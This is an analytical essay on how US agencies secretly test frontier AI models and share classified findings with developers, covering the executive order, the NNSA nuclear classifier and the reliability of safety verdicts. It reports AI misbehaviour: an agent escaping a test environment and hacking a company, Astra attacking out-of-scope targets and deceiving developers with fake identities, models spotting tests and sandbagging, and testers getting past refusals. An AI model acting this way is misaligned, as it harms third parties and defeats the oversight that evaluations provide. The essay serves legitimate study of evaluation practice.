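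By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

The Associated Press's phrase is slightly too strong. On 24 November the center asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps people with a task, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guide is research, but it is about method and does not evaluate any model. A month earlier, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the data company Scale AI announced results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center. The roughly 30 leading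 models it tested got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Scale withheld the questions so that developers could not train their models on them.

On this evidence, the instruction probably still applies to the center's own reports on American models. The center had published no such reports under the CAISI name, so outsiders can't easily tell what difference the instruction has made.

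In the same November report, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties might bring the center more attention and money. The center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. The director hired in April lasted four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

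### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the pause on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, on testing, covers only hacking. It does not mention nuclear weapons, so NNSA's tests do not depend on it.

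Under section 3, the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced hacking ability. They were also to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They were to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. A civilian agency that publishes standards thus lost the lead to agencies that work largely in secret.

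The order is somewhat unclear about how much the NSA's director controls. In one sentence, the president tells the agencies to develop the benchmark and determine the threshold, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, after consultation with the National Cyber Director and others. The most natural reading is that the director decides on the threshold and on which models pass it. In his letter, Budd instead took it to mean that the agencies set the threshold and the director decides when to share the assessments. If he is right, the director also decides what a developer may learn about its own model. Under either reading, the order doesn't require anyone to tell the public anything.

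The order then describes a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The two sides can choose together which trusted partners get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

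Press accounts often summarize the second part as a 30-day review before public release. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, counted from the earlier release to selected partners. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

A developer may still release a model that crosses the threshold for a "covered frontier model", because Section 3 of the order ends with a statement that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Elsewhere in the order, the same label also applies to models that the government wants hospitals, banks and local utilities to have for their own defence. The label is therefore both a warning and a recommendation, and an announcement that said only that a model was "covered" would leave readers unsure which was meant.

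Secrecy could have two sources under this arrangement. The benchmark is classified, so officials may classify scores on it. Access to unreleased models is also subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms, which protect the developer's business. If the government says nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting classified information or a company's launch plans.

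### What came out about the August framework

The 60-day deadline fell on Saturday, 1 August. The following Monday, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finalized the tests, but did not immediately provide details, including which metrics the government would use and how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration had invited Anthropic's representatives to a meeting about the tests on Tuesday. The official also said the framework had met its deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), which stressed that developers could decline to take part.

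In the preceding days, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The public had almost no information for judging whether the government's tests would catch such behaviour.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. The government handed over 132 pages in September, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, were involved. Protect Democracy's lead counsel said the group would keep pressing for the framework and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases.

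Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, describes the framework as a way to decide which models can be released. That goes further than the executive order, which rules out any such licence. Neither Marcus nor anyone else without the framework's text can check whether it follows the order. If the rules were published, people could at least see what kind of decision the test is used for, even if the test itself stayed secret.

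### A senator's account of a Mythos test

Senator Mark Warner described the result of a secret test at a Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that a Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

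Later that month an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. The official said Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies to test highly secure government systems with Mythos. They did this through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving the model to selected organizations so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

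The two accounts agree on the model, the kind of system and the speed, but Warner described a break-in and the official described the discovery of flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an attacker in. To break in, the attacker also has to turn the flaw into a working exploit and get past any other defences, and many flaws never lead to a break-in.

The official did not quite deny Warner's version, however. "Within that time" leaves open whether Mythos or its users exploited the flaws a day or a week later. The official also spoke of "certain" vulnerabilities without saying how many systems were involved, so the statement neither confirms nor contradicts "almost all". Warner may have compressed a longer briefing into one striking sentence, or the official may have been playing down an embarrassing result. Rudd could clarify this, but the public has only Warner's report of what Rudd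 said.

Even an agreed account of the test would need more detail before anyone could use it to judge the model. If the testers gave Mythos the systems' source code or a login, its success would be much weaker evidence of its ability than if it had started from outside. Readers would also need to know how much of the work the human specialists did. There is no baseline for comparison either. A skilled team with older tools might have found the same flaws in a few days, in which case the result would reflect the state of the government's systems as much as Mythos's ability. That month, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits but "not uniquely good".

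The official's account of Mythos stops at finding a flaw. The Kimi K3 report covers the next step, since ExploitBench starts with a flaw already found and measures whether the model can exploit it. Anthropic's partners in government could presumably have published one sentence giving the number of systems tested, the number breached and the access that the model started with. Officials may have had a good reason not to, since a count of breached systems would interest foreign intelligence services. If so, Warner's sentence had already done most of the harm, and the anonymous official's correction gave adversaries little new information while leaving the public with two different accounts.

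### The dispute with Anthropic, and what became of NNSA's tests

Intelligence agencies were working with Anthropic in June even though President Trump had told the whole government in late February to stop working with the company. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic had held to its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon had insisted on access for every lawful purpose. According to Salem, the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

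Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a Friday deadline, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the day before. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered agencies to "immediately cease" using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and, under that designation, barred the military's contractors and suppliers from doing business with it. OpenAI announced soon afterwards that it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

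Mythos made it difficult for the administration to break completely with Anthropic. Axios reported in June that Bessent worried about what the model could do to the financial system, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped to reopen contact with the company. But on 12 June, ten days after signing the executive order, the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for all customers and said the government's concern about a possible security problem did not warrant the step. So the administration could restrict a released model by other means, whatever the executive order said about licensing.

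The February decision affected NNSA's tests. The six-month phase-out ran until the end of August. There appears to have been no public statement on how the Energy Department's review of its Anthropic contracts and uses ended, or on whether the nuclear tests continued.

The order's wording would cover the tests if testing a model counts as using it. But an official might reasonably have argued that the government has more reason to check the models of a company it distrusts. The evidence since then on whether testing continued is indirect. Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview listed CBRN among the areas that unnamed government organizations had tested. CAISI announced in May that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers, which presumably include Anthropic's. Intelligence agencies were using Mythos by June. This makes it plausible that some nuclear testing continued,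 but none of it mentions NNSA. The agency could clear this up by stating whether the partnership still exists, which would reveal nothing about weapons.

### Withholding the name instead of the result

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. The results included chemistry and biology scores, but readers could not tell whose models had been tested. The institute did name the models in its joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3. Anonymous results spare developers embarrassment and show the public how much models in general have improved, but they don't help anyone decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

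The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, took the same approach in November 2026. That spring, it had covertly tested whether Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would help plan a terrorist attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that each model produced a plan in under 12 hours, two for a vehicle bomb and two for a drone attack on the electrical grid, and that outside experts judged the plans workable. Each model at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the testers got around these obstacles.

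GAO withheld its prompts, the details of the plans, and which model produced each plan. It tested each model only once, so its findings show what can happen but not how often. Although the subject is about as sensitive as any unclassified one, GAO still published the date, the number of tests, how long they took, who judged the results and what they concluded. Its officials did not need state secrets law to decide which parts were too dangerous to publish.

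## How cleared testers pass findings to developer staff without clearances

The public wants to know whether a model is dangerous, but the developer's engineers need to know what it did in a classified test so they can make it less dangerous. Most of them hold no clearance, so an official has to decide what they may read. They may get a few numbers, general advice, a list of warning signs, sample prompts or an instruction with no explanation. A company may also employ someone who can read the original report but can't repeat what is in it.

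### How a secret report becomes a readable one

In official usage, downgrading a document means lowering its classification level, for instance from Top Secret to Secret. An engineer without a clearance still cannot read a downgraded document and needs a version with no classified content. NNSA does not seem to have described how it prepares such versions of its AI findings, but classification review works in broadly the same way across the government.

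A reviewer checks the report against a classification guide, which lists the topics in a field and how secret each one is. If a statement touches a secret topic, the reviewer deletes it or makes it vaguer, for example by replacing a score with a range or a named technique with its field of study. The reviewer then considers the remaining text as a whole, because several harmless facts can together reveal a secret. For example, a list of test topics and an unlabelled column of scores may each be harmless, but together they show how the model scored on each topic, which an adversary would want to know. Finally, an official decides who may receive the edited report, since some unclassified text still may not be made public. The Energy Department has a legal category for some of this text, called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information.

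For most secrets, the agency that classified a fact can also declassify it. For Restricted Data, the law also requires a finding that release carries no undue risk, so NNSA's testers can't share a fact just because one engineer needs it. Either the Department of Energy declassifies the fact for everyone or the reviewer removes it. Reviewers also have more to fear from releasing too much than from removing too much, because readers rarely know what is missing and so can't complain.

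Officials lose less detail if they write for readers without clearances from the start. Intelligence agencies do this with "tearlines", passages in a secret report worded so that they can be shared with people who have a lower clearance or none. Export controls work similarly on a larger scale. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that for decades the government published thresholds, such as the key length of an encryption product, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could look up whether a rule applied to its product without knowing why the government had chosen that threshold. De Mooy wants a similar public threshold for AI models, which would help a developer plan a launch but would not help an engineer fix a model.

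### An invented example

Suppose a passport office secretly tests whether a chatbot could help forgers. It asks 120 questions, ten on each of twelve topics. The previous model got 70 right, including two of the ten on laminating the photo page, the step where most forgers fail. The new model gets 66 right, but nine of the ten on lamination. It scores that high on lamination only when the tester first pastes in a table of oven temperatures. The office's specialists conclude that the new model could save a forger months of work.

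The full report contains all of this. A cautious reviewer then removes it piece by piece.

| What the reviewer removes | Reason | What the engineers can no longer work out |
|---|---|---|
| The questions and the model's answers | A good question points to a step that matters | Whether they can make the model do it again |
| The topic of lamination | It identifies the step where forgers fail | Which documents in the training data taught the model this |
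| The pasted table of temperatures | It shows what unlocks the answers | Whether their filters would catch such a conversation |
| The scores by topic | They show forgers what to ask about | Whether the model is weak overall or strong in one place |
| The two totals, replaced by "slightly lower" | Exact totals over time show what the test can detect | Whether the change is more than chance, and whether a later fix works |
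| The estimate of months saved | It reveals how long a forgery takes | How urgent the problem is |

The engineers receive two sentences: "The new model scored slightly lower than its predecessor. The developer should strengthen safeguards against document forgery." The first is accurate, but it makes the new model look safer than its predecessor when it is more dangerous, so the recommendation looks like boilerplate.

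If the engineers act on it anyway, they will probably widen the filter to cover all questions about identity documents. The model may then refuse to help a traveller replace a lost passport, yet still explain lamination to somebody who asks about "plastic cards". The reviewer could have prevented much of this by leaving in one more sentence, which said that the model had improved sharply in a single area. A forger would learn little from that, but the engineers would know that the total was misleading.

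### Summary metrics and general guidance

The invented summary resembles the "high-level metrics and guidance" that Anthropic says it gets from NNSA. Such metrics are more useful to executives than to engineers. An executive deciding whether to release a model can use a score that has risen steadily over three versions, provided the testers used the same questions and tried equally hard each time. If the questions got harder partway through, the trend means little, so a developer needs to know at least whether the test has changed. Testers could usually disclose this safely because it is a fact about procedure.

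General guidance passes review easily because it is vague, but for the same reason engineers can't tell whether they have followed it. Advice to be more careful with a subject might mean that the model knows too much, that its safeguards are easy to get around, or only that the testers are nervous. Each requires different work. Engineers can retrain a model that knows too much or put a stronger filter in front of it, but if a safeguard is weak, they need to repair it.

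The June executive order lets officials use their judgement in sharing the NSA's assessments of AI models' hacking ability. The text in the Federal Register does not limit sharing to the model's developer, so in principle an assessment could also go to a competitor or a university. A developer might prefer to see the assessment first and not have it shared with anyone else.

Outsiders can't tell how much information developers receive under this arrangement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies had to release results or even say whether they had taken part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", but that doesn't show whether the company received a detailed technical briefing or a short phone call.

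### NNSA's indicator list and Anthropic's artificial prompts

The best documented exchange produced Anthropic's nuclear classifier. It began with NNSA's shareable list of indicators, or warning signs, that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it then had to test.

Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so it would not give NNSA real conversations for testing the classifier. NNSA had to keep its own material classified. Anthropic wrote that these limits on sharing between an agency and a company were harder to deal with than the technical work. The two used invented conversations instead. NNSA supplied example prompts, from which Anthropic generated a larger set, some worrying and some innocent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*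 gives the number as more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

An indicator can pass review because it can point to a subject without confirming any fact about it. In the passport example, one indicator might be a user who asks about both oven temperatures and photo pages. The office could list it among forty others so that readers could not tell which one mattered most. However, the other indicators would cause extra false alarms, and engineers would not know which to handle with special care.

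NNSA's labels reveal little because they confirm whether a conversation was harmful or benign, and NNSA could call a conversation harmful even if the physics in it was wrong. Confirming that a technical answer was correct would have disclosed much more. Someone who could submit unlimited prompts could still use the labels to gradually map where NNSA draws the line, but a few hundred labels for one company seems a modest risk.

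As far as Anthropic has said, its engineers did not get the reasons behind NNSA's list of indicators. Without those reasons, they can recognize conversations that resemble the examples but have trouble recognizing ones that are dangerous in a new way. They also can't tell whether NNSA left out an indicator because it was too secret to share. If it did, the classifier has a blind spot that NNSA probably could not point out without revealing the secret.

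### What the 96% measures

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that roughly 73% of the prompts were harmful. With 300 prompts, that would mean about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 benign ones.

Eighty benign conversations are a small sample for a claim about false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in 30 would still have nearly a 7% chance of getting all 80 right. Real users also differ from the test set because very few people who ask about nuclear subjects want a weapon. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were worrying, a false alarm rate of just 1% would produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

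Anthropic took the zero false positives to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. But in the same post, it reported that the classifier did flag some after the company began running it on a share of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and some of the flagged conversations were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this episode, which is more informative than the 96% figure.

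The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This is encouraging, because nobody had designed those prompts to suit the classifier. But Anthropic does not say how many such prompts the classifier caught or missed.

Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's list and wrote the test prompts from NNSA's examples, so a high score shows mainly that the classifier follows NNSA's guidance. The classifier would score just as well if that guidance had left out something important. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic had used synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it, but Anthropic's post does not say so. If the same prompts were used for both, the score would be inflated. Even with separate prompts, repeated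 adjustment could have fitted the classifier to the kind of examples that NNSA supplied.

Because of Anthropic's duty to protect its users, the NNSA specialists who could recognize a dangerous conversation could not look at real ones. Anthropic's staff could, but they had only the list to judge them by. When the classifier flagged the conversations about the Middle East, Anthropic decided they were benign. It was surely right about news discussions. A conversation with a skilled engineer who never mentions weapons would be much harder to judge, and the artificial prompts are little evidence of how well the company would do.

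### Instructions without the finding

A government can also withhold the finding and tell the developer what to do. The clearest public example is the June 2026 directive on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models. Mondaq's *License To Model* explains that the Commerce Department used its export control powers and cited reports that users could override the safeguards on Fable 5. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, probably too little time to sort its customers by nationality.

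Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". By De Mooy's count, the shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted nineteen days and OpenAI's restricted release lasted two weeks.

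Both measures controlled who could use a model, and neither required a change to a particular safeguard. There seems to be no public case of officials ordering such a change after a classified test, and it is unclear whether a classified test prompted either measure. Limiting access is useful to officials who must keep a finding secret, because the order reveals almost nothing about it.

An order to change a safeguard would be harder to write. If the passport office told the developer to block questions about lamination, everyone who saw the new filter would learn the sensitive step, so the office would have to make the order much broader. The engineers could follow a broad order, but they could not tell whether a smaller change would have been enough. They would also have to wait for the government to test the model again to learn whether the change had worked.

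### Employees with clearances

A developer can learn more about a classified finding by employing people cleared to read it. OpenAI planned to have its own cleared researchers advise on uses of its models at the weapons laboratories. Anthropic did not mention cleared employees in its account of the NNSA exchange, but it may have some.

A cleared employee with a need to know can visit a secure room, read the report, question the testers and perhaps see the transcripts. But the employee can't describe the finding to uncleared colleagues, even in general terms, or confirm a correct guess. People who receive a clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement that still binds them after they leave the job, and disclosing classified information can be a crime. Acting on the finding is also risky. If a researcher came back from a briefing and started removing one kind of document from the training data,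 colleagues could guess what the testers had found.

The cleared employee also cannot fix the problem alone. A filter rule that spells out the secret would be classified, so it could not be stored with the company's ordinary code. Training a model on the classified transcripts would be worse, since the secret might then appear in its answers. The employee would need a rule that works without revealing why, and an official would first have to approve it through the same review that NNSA's list went through.

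The developer's cleared employees may be most useful before and during the test. They know how the model behaves and can tell the testers when a prompt is poor, when a tool is missing, or when a refusal came from a filter rather than a lack of knowledge. This advice goes from the company to the government, so secrecy is much less of an obstacle. An uncleared engineer could give written advice beforehand, but only someone who sees the transcripts will notice a mistake in time to correct it.

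An executive without a clearance may also have to decide whether to launch a model by trusting one cleared employee, who can say whether the test result is fine but can't explain why. The company can't freely choose that employee, since the government decides who gets a clearance and can take it away. The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers.

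### When the engineers receive the flaw itself

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 shows how much faster this process can go without these restrictions. ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and visit websites for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to it and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two new security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using for the session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

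At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

A cautious reviewer might instead have told OpenAI only that testers had found a moderate weakness in the agent's security and that the company should strengthen its protections. OpenAI's engineers might then have looked at the two flaws separately, concluded, as CAISI first did, that neither could be exploited, and left them alone. They needed to know how the two flaws could be combined.

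Anthropic had a similar experience with its safeguards against harmful requests. Government testers found a way to disguise such requests that worked across many subjects. Because the engineers could study the method, they redesigned that part of the system instead of just blocking one trick. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute met about once a week between May and August 2025 and worked through more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some reports led to product changes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or to further training of its classifiers.

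These accounts come mainly from companies that had an interest in making the partnerships look good. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to "concrete security improvements", and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the access both companies gave to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither body repeats the one-business-day figure or the 50% success rate.

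The comparison with nuclear testing is also imperfect. Once OpenAI has fixed a flaw in ChatGPT Agent, information about the flaw is of little use to an attacker. A fact about weapons can't be fixed, so it stays dangerous after the engineers have read it, and telling them puts it on one more company's computers.

But some findings from a nuclear test may be much more like the ChatGPT Agent flaws. If NNSA's testers found a phrasing that defeats Claude's safeguards on any subject, they could demonstrate it with a harmless question and leave out everything nuclear. Anthropic's engineers could then reproduce and fix the problem. Testers could often separate how they got past the safeguards from what the model knows, and send Anthropic the full method. Anthropic has not said whether NNSA does this.

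Findings from tests of hacking ability may be getting harder to share openly. Hindustan Times cites analysts who think CAISI is unlikely to keep sharing findings with the public and other researchers if security agencies gain more control. The NSA could find the same kind of flaw that OpenAI fixed in a day, but the developer might learn of it only after a classification review.

### Reproducing, explaining and disputing a result

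Engineers normally start by reproducing a problem. With a nuclear finding, uncleared staff don't have the question that caused it, and searching for it themselves raises legal problems. If Zhang and Henderson are right about the born-secret rule, an engineer who questioned a model about weapon design until it gave a good answer could produce Restricted Data on an ordinary office computer. The engineer probably wouldn't know, because recognizing a good answer takes knowledge the engineer lacks.

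Finding the cause is also hard without the model's exact answer. A model may have learned a dangerous fact from one document or pieced it together from hundreds of ordinary ones. Researchers who have the answer can search the training data for similar text, or retrain a small model without some of the documents and compare the results. If they are told only that the subject is nuclear weapons, they could remove everything that looks related, but they would lose a good deal of reactor physics and medical science and still not know whether they had removed the right documents.

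People can dispute a result only if they know something about what the testers did. A result can be wrong because the answer key contains mistakes, or because a specialist gave a model credit for something that any textbook explains. Anthropic could argue with the government in June 2026 because it knew roughly what the concern was, and outside security experts could join in because they used comparable models every day. Nobody outside the government could have argued that way about a secret score.

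The June executive order sets out no procedure for a developer that disagrees with the NSA's assessment of its model, and it states that it creates no right enforceable in court. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. A developer can still complain privately or withdraw from the programme, which is voluntary. It has a reason to do so when a result threatens to delay a launch, but not when a mistaken result makes its model look safe. Its engineers also have almost no way of noticing a mistake of that kind.

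## What a brief verdict does and does not establish

A developer's uncleared engineers know their own model, but members of the public know much less and usually have only a brief verdict to go on. A company might announce, "Government experts evaluated the model and we deployed it with appropriate safeguards." This example is invented, but it resembles the passages on government testing in several system cards.

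### Five checks

Someone who wants to rely on the sentence needs the answers to five questions.

| Check | What a reader can conclude | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test take place? | Probably, since officials would know if the claim were false | The agency and the month |
| Did it use the released model? | Perhaps, but "the model" could mean an early version or a whole family | The version, and whether its safeguards were on |
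| Was it a good test? | Almost nothing beyond the word "experts" | The number of trials, the prompts and tools allowed, and what the testers compared the model with |
| Does the summary match the result? | Nothing, because the company gives no result | The level that would have worried the testers, and whether the model reached it |
| Did the developer act on it? | The company has some safeguards, which it may have planned anyway | A change that followed from the finding |

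A company is unlikely to invent a government test, because officials could expose the lie. A bigger worry is that it will say something true but leave out the important part, as a test with published results shows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute put Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. It offered malicious code to software projects and created fake identities to deceive their developers, though none of the projects or people were real.

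OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor and released it with extra monitoring. The invented sentence would accurately summarize all this, but it would be just as accurate if the institute had found nothing in a thousand runs. Because OpenAI published the counts, readers can judge whether the safeguards were appropriate.

### The argument readers fill in

The sentence is reassuring because readers expand it into an argument:

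1. The testers are expert.
2. They tested this model.
3. They tried hard enough to find out what it could do.
4. They found no unacceptable risk.
5. The developer heard the result and acted on it.

The conclusion is that the model is safe enough to release. The company has claimed the first premise, implied the second and hinted at the fifth, while readers have supplied the third and fourth themselves.

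The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 59%. They are probably not independent, since testers who are careful about one thing tend to be careful about the rest, so the real chance would be somewhat higher, though still lower than the chance that any single premise is true.

### Whether the testers are expert

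This premise is strongest for nuclear weapons, because no private evaluator can replace the government's specialists. But the sentence doesn't identify the experts. A weapons designer from Los Alamos and a computer scientist from CAISI would both count as experts, and they would notice different things.

A weapons specialist may also be poor at getting answers out of a language model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Questions that brought out this ability well in one model could give results little better than chance with another. Weapons testers could have the same problem if they used a fixed set of prompts for every model. The scores would be easy to compare from year to year, but the prompts might suit some models better than others.

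The best reply is that weapons specialists can learn prompting, or get help with it from CAISI and the developer, whereas nobody can quickly acquire a career's knowledge of weapons. That seems right, provided the two groups work together. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state who graded the answers and how often human graders agreed. Publishing the rate of agreement would support the premise much better than the word "experts" does, without revealing anything about weapons.

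### Whether they tested this model

Developers save many versions of a model during training. Anthropic calls them "snapshots" in its Mythos Preview card, and also describes a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Outside testers who need time before a launch may have to work with an early snapshot. OpenAI disclosed that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, but a company could call any of these versions "the model" without saying which one was tested.

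A difference between the tested and public versions matters less if the testers had the one without safeguards, since it will usually reveal more. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI's agreements also allow for more testing after a model's release. That helps only if someone does the later testing, and the brief verdict doesn't mention any.

A developer can also apply its verdict on one model to another. Anthropic issued no new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8, on the grounds that the model was no advance on Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the earlier verdict carries over. This reasoning works if a model that is weaker overall is weaker at everything. It could fail for a model like the invented passport chatbot, which scored lower in total but much higher on lamination.

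### Whether they tried hard enough

When a model does badly in a test, it may lack the knowledge, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or a safeguard may have got in the way. McCaslin and colleagues complain that readers often can't tell which. Safeguards are less likely to explain a poor result in government tests, because developers frequently give the testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The remaining questions are how well the testers prompted the model and how much testing they did.

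The number of trials matters even if every answer was harmless. If the model gives an alarming answer with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. This is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

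If a model gives no alarming answers in 30 trials, this shows with 95% confidence only that it gives them less than about 10% of the time. With 300 such trials, the limit falls to about 1%. Even that may not be reassuring, because attackers can try again. With a 1% chance per attempt, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one alarming answer.

Public test sets have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts the limit on a model's true rate of harmful answers at 0.57% if it gives none in response to 520 prompts, and at 0.14% if it gives none in response to 2,100. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would give no harmful answers to a well-known set of 313 prompts 73% of the time. Testers would need nearly 3,000 prompts to cut that chance to 5%, and the largest set reviewed had 2,100.

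These limits assume that the trials are independent, and in a knowledge test they often aren't. If 300 questions are spread over ten topics, and the model gets either every question on a topic right or every one wrong, the testers have closer to ten trials than 300, and the limit rises from 1% to about 26%.

The formula suits prompts drawn at random, so it may undervalue the work of a good red-teamer, who goes straight for the places where a model is likely to reveal something it shouldn't. Thirty conversations with a skilled specialist may be more informative than 300 routine questions. But readers can take this into account only if they know the testers worked this way. The brief verdict would be equally true after a month of red teaming or one afternoon with a list of questions.

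### Models that recognize a test

Thorough testing could also produce a misleading result if the model gives worse answers when it recognizes a test. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

Recent models are fairly good at recognizing tests. Li and colleagues used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by how reliably it rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big commercial developers scored higher than that developer's older models. But the researchers asked the models directly, and did not measure whether a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested or behaves differently as a result.

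Apollo tested Astra for three days. In 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning included a mention that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, 50.6% of Astra's samples did. Apollo concluded that, given this and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

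Apollo's conclusion came from tests for deception, so it doesn't transfer directly to nuclear tests, which measure knowledge. A model trained to behave well may behave especially well in what looks like a test, but it is less clear why it would get its physics wrong. OpenAI did find that Astra could underperform without being caught by monitors built to detect sandbagging, but only after researchers had told it to underperform.

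Developers also look for sandbagging. Anthropic had a model read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and related versions, looking for deliberate underperformance or refusals. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thinks this relies too much on models admitting in their visible reasoning that they are holding back. He says Anthropic considers a model unlikely to sandbag regularly without ever mentioning it, but he doubts that this will stay true.

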